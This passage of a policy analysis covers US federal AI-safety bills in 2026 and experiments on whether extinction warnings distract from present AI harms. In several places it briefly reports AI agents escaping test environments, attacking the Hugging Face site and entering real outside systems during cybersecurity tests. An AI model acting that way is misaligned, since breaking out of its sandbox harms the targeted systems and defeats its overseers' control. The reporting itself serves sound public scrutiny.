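The duties would increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or at release. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending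 would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", which would be licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department and have access to unredacted records at any time. Because the heaviest duties would fall on the largest companies, the bill would be poorly suited to protecting them from new competitors.

Unlike the auditors in Illinois, the verifiers would judge whether, given a company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The question is sensible but may be impossible to answer. In the Brookhaven study of 1957, experts' guesses at the odds of a reactor disaster differed by a factor of 10,000. If estimates for AI vary as widely, the same model could pass or fail depending on whose guess the verifier used.

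The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The state laws include no such power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

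If an AI agent escaped during a test, the loss of control would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike under California's SB 53. The emergency power also covers development and internal use, which would avoid the doubt in Europe about whether the AI Act applies to a model before release. The summary includes no protection for whistleblowers, even though the bill became prominent because an employee spoke out.

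In return, states could not impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. According to the summary, the clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Roll Call reported a three-year limit on preemption, but the summary of the July bill does not mention one. A permanent ban would be a much larger concession than a three-year one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier discussion draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping.

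Representative Jay Obernolte promoted the bill as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to his office. Obernolte, a Republican, was using the AI race to argue for audits and emergency orders. This is some evidence against the critics of race framing, but it would be stronger if the House had voted on the bill.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Earlier that month, her deputy chief of staff had said she would seek to have leading models independently evaluated against safety standards and to clarify through legislation when companies are liable for what their AI systems do.

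The other proposals would give the government different powers:

- **Testing.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Under the bill they introduced in 2025, a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model.
- **Shutdown.** Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted every powerful model to have a "kill switch" that a person could operate. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down. A switch of this kind would be little use against a copy that had already spread to computers outside the developer's control.
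- **A pause.** Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This was the proposal closest to what Coxon's warning seemed to call for, and also the one most exposed to Johnson's argument about China.
- **Blocking releases.** A Senate draft that Stan described in September would let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model, while overriding state laws.

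John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was also working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but had not published it by mid-September. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. Senators who wanted a law disagreed about how strict it should be.

### What Congress and the White House did

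None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that by early September the House had only referred that bill to two committees, on the day it was introduced. Republican leaders decided what came to the floor, and Johnson planned no action on AI safety before the recess. The AI-related bill he scheduled for September concerned data centres. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported after the election that the Republican-led Congress had declined to pass legislation restricting AI. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee.

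Congress applied some scrutiny but passed no statute. In October senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. As members of the minority party, they could not compel the companies to answer. According to a report linked from the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), senators questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, at the start of December, and he acknowledged that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China. That hearing owed more to the race with China than to Coxon.

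The executive branch may already have been doing more than Congress. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hawley said in September that the administration was informally doing some of the testing his bill would require, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". If ARI is right, the government was using a power that Trump had chosen not to create in his June order. That would be closer to what securitisation theory predicts than anything in the bills, because nobody outside the government could check the criteria or appeal against a decision. The FRONTIER Act would limit the government's power as well as increase it, because its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over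 imminent catastrophic risk.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). The choice of Clayton fits O'Shaughnessy's prediction that talk of superintelligence would push AI towards security bodies. Trahan had hoped to prevent that shift by putting oversight in the Commerce Department. The announcement alone does not give the task force legal power to fine a company or block a model, so it is not evidence of deeper oversight.

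Trump softened his language in early November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, but the new Congress will not meet until January. Casar wanted AI executives to testify under oath, which Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand. Passing a law will be harder. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) said the party could hold up to 56 Senate seats. With 56, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republicans to reach 67 votes if every senator votes, as well as two-thirds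 of the House. It might be easier to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, a tactic that supporters of preemption have already tried.

### The dispute over a select committee

Several Democrats wanted a new committee on AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed one within days of Coxon's post, and Lieu privately suggested one to House leaders. Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026) reported a similar proposal from Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on 29 September. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader. The next day the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly.

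Supporters point out that AI affects the work of many committees and changes faster than part-time specialists can follow. Hickenlooper wanted the new committee to complement the existing ones and shine a "constant spotlight" on AI. He also wrote that it would help present Democrats as the party Americans could trust on AI. The opponents were mostly members who feared losing jurisdiction. They have a better argument in the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because oversight of reactors deepened only when other committees got involved.

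One senior Democrat, who thought Coxon was wrong, supported a select committee because other members' staff would not have to learn about AI if the committee could "do that work for me". A committee used this way might know more about AI than Congress does now but leave everyone else less able to tell if it was failing.

### Warnings, break-ins, polls and an election

Most of these bills were introduced before Coxon's post, so it cannot have prompted them. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs a year earlier, and the FRONTIER Act was almost seven weeks old. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The change was clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

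OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its own models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed these cases between 30 July and 9 September, so the news was still coming out in the week of Coxon's post.

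Legislators usually cited the break-ins when they explained why Congress should act. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said when it was introduced that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders for an urgent response to "recent incidents", which they called warning shots. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) cites both the Hugging Face attacks and the later warnings as background to the letter.

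These explanations suggest that the break-ins mattered more than the warnings, but they are not conclusive. A senator whose attention was caught by the extinction warnings might cite a hacked website instead because it is less embarrassing. The September letters came about a week after Coxon's post and much longer after the first break-ins, which suggests that the warnings affected the timing. But Congress is normally away in August, so some of the delay after the break-ins would have happened anyway.

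The break-ins also made the warnings more believable, and the warnings encouraged people to see a failed test as a sign of something worse. If Congress reacted because of the combination, there is no correct way to say how much each contributed. Nobody can observe how Congress would have reacted to the break-ins without hearing from Coxon. Europe offers only a partial comparison. Officials there had also heard the warnings, but the AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins without waiting for a new law.

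Public opinion gave politicians another reason to act. AsiaOne describes an October Reuters poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new rules. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Respondents could endorse guardrails without giving anything up, and these questions do not distinguish worries about extinction from worries about jobs or electricity bills. Without matching polls from before 8 September, the results also cannot show that Coxon changed anyone's mind.

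The election mixed these concerns further. Voters had turned against data centres and their electricity use, and two days after the vote Schumer named protection from higher energy costs as one of his priorities. In his letter, Hickenlooper mentions young people's careers, farmers' water, and energy bills before mentioning a catastrophic incident. Democrats would probably have planned AI bills for 2027 even if Coxon had kept his job, though perhaps fewer of them would have asked for powers over the most advanced models.

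### Did the alarm help?

Solender reports that the doomsday warnings "breathed new life" into existing bipartisan proposals. Lieu, Trahan and Obernolte promoted their bills harder, members of both parties signed letters together, and the idea of a select committee gained wide support. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict this surge and a later decline. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought the odds of legislation were "much higher than people anticipate" because a crisis could overcome the President's opposition. If he is right, a stalled bill that is ready and has sponsors in both parties is still useful, because Congress could take it up in a crisis.

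The warnings also damaged the speakers' credibility with some members, including the senior Democrat who favoured a select committee. Trump's posts made doubt about the danger a matter of party loyalty, which may have made it harder for Republicans to support even a modest bill. But the damage is easy to exaggerate, because Trump had opposed AI regulation since returning to office and Johnson might have refused a vote anyway. Republicans such as Hawley, Obernolte and Moran kept their names on their bills. The Democrats' main disagreement, over whether a federal law should displace state ones, also predated the warnings.

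Congress's failure to pass a law in the autumn is only weak evidence that extinction warnings don't lead to legislation, because the House was in session for so few days. The next Congress will be a better test, especially if it has to choose between spending its time on data centres and on the AI models they run.

| | Action taken, September to early December 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July version (not passed) | Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (not passed) |
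|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom do the overseers hear?** | Nvidia's head, at a Senate hearing; AI companies, through letters; worried employees, mainly through the press | Developers and licensed verifiers, with public comment on rules | Developers and government testers |
| **What must developers disclose?** | Nothing new by law; House Democrats requested security practices and unintended actions | Safety frameworks, audit reports and model reports to the public; serious incidents to the government | What the Energy Department needs for its tests |
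| **What can the overseer stop or correct?** | Nothing new by law; the administration was reportedly already blocking some releases informally | Development, release or internal use of a model, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Deployment by a developer that refuses to take part |
| **Is it independent of promoters?** | Partly; the President opposes robust regulation, while his intelligence director leads the new task force | Partly; verifiers need a licence, but companies hire them and the Commerce Department promotes industry | Partly; the Energy Department also hosts AI data centres |
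| **How much time does it take?** | Four House working days between the first reaction and the recess; new Congress in January | Seven weeks from draft to bill; 180 days for the main rules if it passes | More than a year since introduction, without becoming law |

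## Experiments and counts: does talk of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

When the extinction warnings reached Congress in September 2026, the House had four working days left before its recess, and any time it spent on rogue AI was time it could not spend on hiring software. Critics of such warnings have argued since 2023 that catastrophic risks too often take attention from other concerns. The earlier cases gave mixed evidence of this crowding out, and none had a control group. Several researchers have since run experiments, and there are also some useful counts.

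### What the critics claim

Kayser-Bril puts the claim most strongly, as a theory of industry strategy. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by saying that more research was needed. In this account, AI companies answer such evidence by pointing to something worse in the future. Kayser-Bril doesn't assume that the companies conspired, and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

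Bareis and colleagues make a more academic version of the argument. In September 2024 they searched two databases of scholarly papers and found 233 records on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, they had 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. Few of the papers dealt with politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that speculation about existential risk harms the regulation of present dangers. But they reviewed only papers about existential risk, so their review can show what that literature neglects, but not whether legislators neglected the same things.

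In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Some lawmakers have also agreed with this criticism. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

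People who say that extinction talk "distracts" may mean that the public worries less about present harms, that lawmakers spend less time on them, or that funders and agencies give them less money and fewer staff. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring software while a committee drops it from the agenda. The claim about money and staff is the most plausible before looking at any data, because an official checking a company's bioweapons tests cannot investigate a recruitment firm at the same time.

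Each version of the distraction argument is also a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT increased investment and the investment then made people more worried about extinction.

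### Extinction headlines and 10,800 readers

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

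Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the items from real news in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in the answers would reflect the subject of the headlines and not the writing style.

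Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between the people who read extinction headlines and the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
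| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
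| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously when it is below 0.05. The adjustment matters because the three experiments tested 69 hypotheses. Even if none of them were true, about 3.5 (69 × 0.05) would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

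The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity for ordinary harm, and in the first experiment those ratings rose too. In the third experiment, people in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result in the table favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the people it tested. The two experiments were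 not identical, though, because half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated only one immediate harm, chosen at random, whereas those in the third rated them all.

Ratings have a more basic weakness as a test of crowding out. A person can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a committee has limited hours to divide between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the outcomes or consider signing a petition, but they test the distraction claim only on the ratings in the published article.

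The participants were also ordinary members of the public who read five headlines once, so the study doesn't show how three years of such headlines would affect people, or how they would affect a senator's staff. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly careful, treating the result as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

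### Do warnings of extinction make people act?

Public concern matters to a legislator mainly when people call the office about it, and extinction does badly on that measure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which were the most and least compelling. A typical person therefore saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3). Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

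The paper overstates this slightly. Its summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can drag down a whole theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The authors work for organisations that want the public to mobilise over AI, but they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do badly.

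A forced choice like this one shows which message people prefer, but it cannot detect crowding out. People must pick one message over another, so their choices don't show whether reading about extinction made anyone care less about jobs.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, got a similar result from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various AI harms, and extinction scored lowest on willingness to act, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online post about how campaigners should talk about AI.

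In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, warnings about AI catastrophe raised support for regulation above that of a control group, whether their tone was fearful, hopeful or mixed. Fearful versions raised the sense of danger most, but hopeful ones raised support for regulation more because they also persuaded people that regulation could work. This is consistent with extinction warnings coming last in the earlier comparison if they have a small effect and warnings about job losses have a larger one.

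These findings are awkward for both sides of the argument. If warnings of extinction barely affect the public, they can hardly be crowding out its other concerns, but they are also a poor way to get it to demand deeper oversight, which is what the people giving the warnings hope for.

Campaigners have responded by joining the two subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people over jobs and children to create political demand for rules on AI risk in general. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups that began with present concerns and moved on to catastrophe. The researchers found that people needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible, and in the second round they used the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Participants then talked about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The second script also admitted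 that the danger sounded like science fiction, so it is unclear which change brought the films to mind. The results still suggest that a present harm can make a future one more believable rather than crowd it out.

### Testing the race frame

Critics make the same complaint about talk of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story is crowding out meaningful policy. It quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

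A randomised test of framing AI as a race between countries, run before ChatGPT's release, found much weaker effects on the public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, divided Americans into four groups. One read a news item in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Two others read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war; one version quoted Elon Musk, and the other included Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people. The control group read no article. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race, for instance by agreeing common safety standards.

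Most of the articles had little effect on people's answers, but the Musk version cut agreement with military investment by 27%. The article urging Americans to stay ahead had no clear effect on either answer. People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), which means many saw no conflict between racing and cooperating.

A design flaw makes this null result hard to interpret. Before the groups separated, all participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The control group had therefore already seen the race frame, and the experiment measured only the added effect of an article. It also asked about weapons and diplomacy, and someone could want both a larger military AI budget and strict rules for chatbots.

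Polls since then show that answers depend heavily on the question. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans, most of whom considered American leadership in AI important. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research poll in which most voters said they would choose stricter rules even if China might gain the lead. These results are compatible, since people can value leadership and still put safety first when asked to choose. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question was framed. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. That question described a particular policy as well as a reason for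 it, so the 19-point gap does not isolate the effect of framing.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Public opinion may be a poor guide to what legislators do. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators take their priorities from constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence than other constituents. Extinction headlines could therefore change a legislature's agenda by influencing a few thousand activists, even if they don't affect the average citizen.

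For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. The emails went out in late 2021 and invited the offices to a webinar on AI that December. There were six versions. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as the control and described the think tank. In each pair, one version was about economic and technological competition and the other was about ethics. The competition story was about the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

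An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Those are relative increases, so a rise from 30 to 40 offices per thousand would count as 33%. The competition and ethics versions did equally well, and *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive.

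The result is evidence against the idea that emails about China always get more attention from legislators than emails about other subjects. It doesn't show how legislators respond to talk of extinction, because no version of the email mentioned it and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. The experiment also couldn't have detected crowding out, because each office received only one version and so didn't have to divide its attention between the China story and the arrest of Robert Williams.

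Engagement is also very different from scrutiny. The person who clicks may be an intern, and a legislator may read about competition with China to attract an AI company to the district. Attending a webinar doesn't change the answer to any of the five questions about depth. Interest can even precede a loss of support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories advocates tell to build state legislators' support for early childcare policies can undermine it.

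Adam Zelizer used a more demanding measure, legislators' positions on real bills. He describes the study in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. While working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16. He could then compare a legislator's positions on bills with and without a briefing. The bills were not about AI, but the same method would work for AI bills.

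Surveys of local officials in the United States give a rough idea of how opinion changed when warnings of extinction were new. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Large majorities also favoured measures against ordinary harms, including stricter data privacy rules (80%) and help with retraining (76%). These officials evidently had not stopped worrying about ordinary harms, but ChatGPT alone could explain the whole increase in support for regulation.

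Legislators may also avoid addressing a present harm for reasons unrelated to extinction. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that early AI lawmaking was often flexible, partly because legislators could shift the subject to less controversial issues. Hardly anyone objects to a bill on deepfakes, but one on discrimination divides the parties and alarms employers. This could produce the neglect of present harms that critics attribute to talk of catastrophe.

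### Searches, grants and laws

After the alarm about AI catastrophe in the spring of 2023, members of Congress kept introducing bipartisan bills on present harms, including bills on workers' rights in July and on deepfakes and election interference in September. Biden's executive order that October also covered fraud, bias and lost jobs. By contrast, at the international AI Safety Summit in Britain in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British government said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle the ordinary harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if those bodies do handle them.

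Google searches show a similar pattern. After the alarm, searches for algorithmic bias were half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the alarm. Searches for AI ethics rose by one standard deviation and those for copyright by 1.3, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation. General excitement about AI raises many such searches at once. After an adjustment for this, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and AI ethics, slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and no clear change in those about algorithmic bias. The adjustment is crude, since a famous novelist's lawsuit, for example, could raise interest in copyright for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

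Trippenbach and colleagues looked at a longer period and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. As far as search data can show, reports of a present harm led people to look up regulation after two years of extinction warnings had not.

Grants to critics of present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations plan slowly, so the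 2023 grants may reflect decisions made before the alarm. The grants also don't show how much talented researchers, or agencies with fixed budgets, shifted towards catastrophe.

The figures on bills and grants end in 2023, so laws are a better guide to the years since. In the count of state laws in the section on California, New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk accounted for none of California's AI laws in 2024 and one in four in 2025. That rise does not by itself show crowding out, because California passed the most AI laws on other subjects in 2024, when the argument about catastrophe was fiercest. The count also leaves out agency rules, such as California's on automated hiring.

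Rising totals can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a legislature considers 20 AI bills one year, 16 of them on present harms, and 100 the next year, 40 of them on present harms. Someone who denies crowding out can say that the number of bills on present harms more than doubled, while someone who believes in it can say that their share fell from 80% to 40%. Both figures are correct, but neither shows what caused the change. That depends on how many bills on present harms the legislature would have considered in the second year without the talk of catastrophe. If it would have considered 60, such talk displaced 20 bills, and if it would have considered 30, such talk added ten.

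Totals can also rise because states copy each other. The Trump administration regards the many state AI laws as a patchwork, while *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, presents them as evidence of what Americans want. A tally that gives a minor task force the same weight as a ban cannot settle that dispute, or show whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns.

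### A study that would settle it

A better count would measure something scarce, which in hearings is speaking time. Researchers could take every hearing on AI in the Senate Commerce and Judiciary Committees, the House Energy and Commerce and Judiciary Committees, and the legislatures of perhaps a dozen states, and record how many minutes went to each kind of harm. Baumgartner and Jones tracked the number and tone of hearings on nuclear power, and Leach sorted AI testimony into themes without counting them. This study would need to both sort and count, with two people separately coding each transcript with the dates removed. For statutes and agency rules, the coders would record which harm each section addresses and what disclosure requirements or powers to stop a product it adds, so that a study commission would not count the same as a licence.

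The period should begin in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and run to the end of 2028. That covers both peaks of alarm, in spring 2023 and September 2026, and all of the next Congress.

The effect of catastrophe warnings is hard to isolate because ChatGPT increased interest in every AI harm shortly before the warnings first peaked. Comparing AI with other technologies would help a little. The same committees deal with children's safety on social media and the sale of personal data, where almost nobody talks about extinction, but alarm about AI could take time from those subjects too, which would make them a misleading baseline. State legislative calendars allow a better comparison. Some legislatures meet for only a month or so each year and others for most of it, so only some were in session when the warnings peaked, though all had heard of ChatGPT. If crowding out is real,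 time spent on discrimination and privacy should have fallen in the legislatures that were in session, compared with their own earlier record and with states that met some months later. Full-time legislatures also have more staff and more AI companies nearby, so researchers would have to compare states of similar capacity.

The equivalent records for money and staff are agency budgets and the hours officials log on each subject. The EU's AI Office would be a good place to start because it handles both catastrophic risks and some ordinary ones.

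An experiment could then test directly whether warnings of catastrophe displace other concerns. Researchers working with a legislative caucus, as Zelizer did, could brief some members on catastrophic risk throughout a session, some on discrimination, some on both and some on neither. They would record which bills the members sponsored, what they asked witnesses and how they voted. If members briefed on both topics did less about discrimination than members briefed on discrimination alone, the warnings of catastrophe displaced some of that work.
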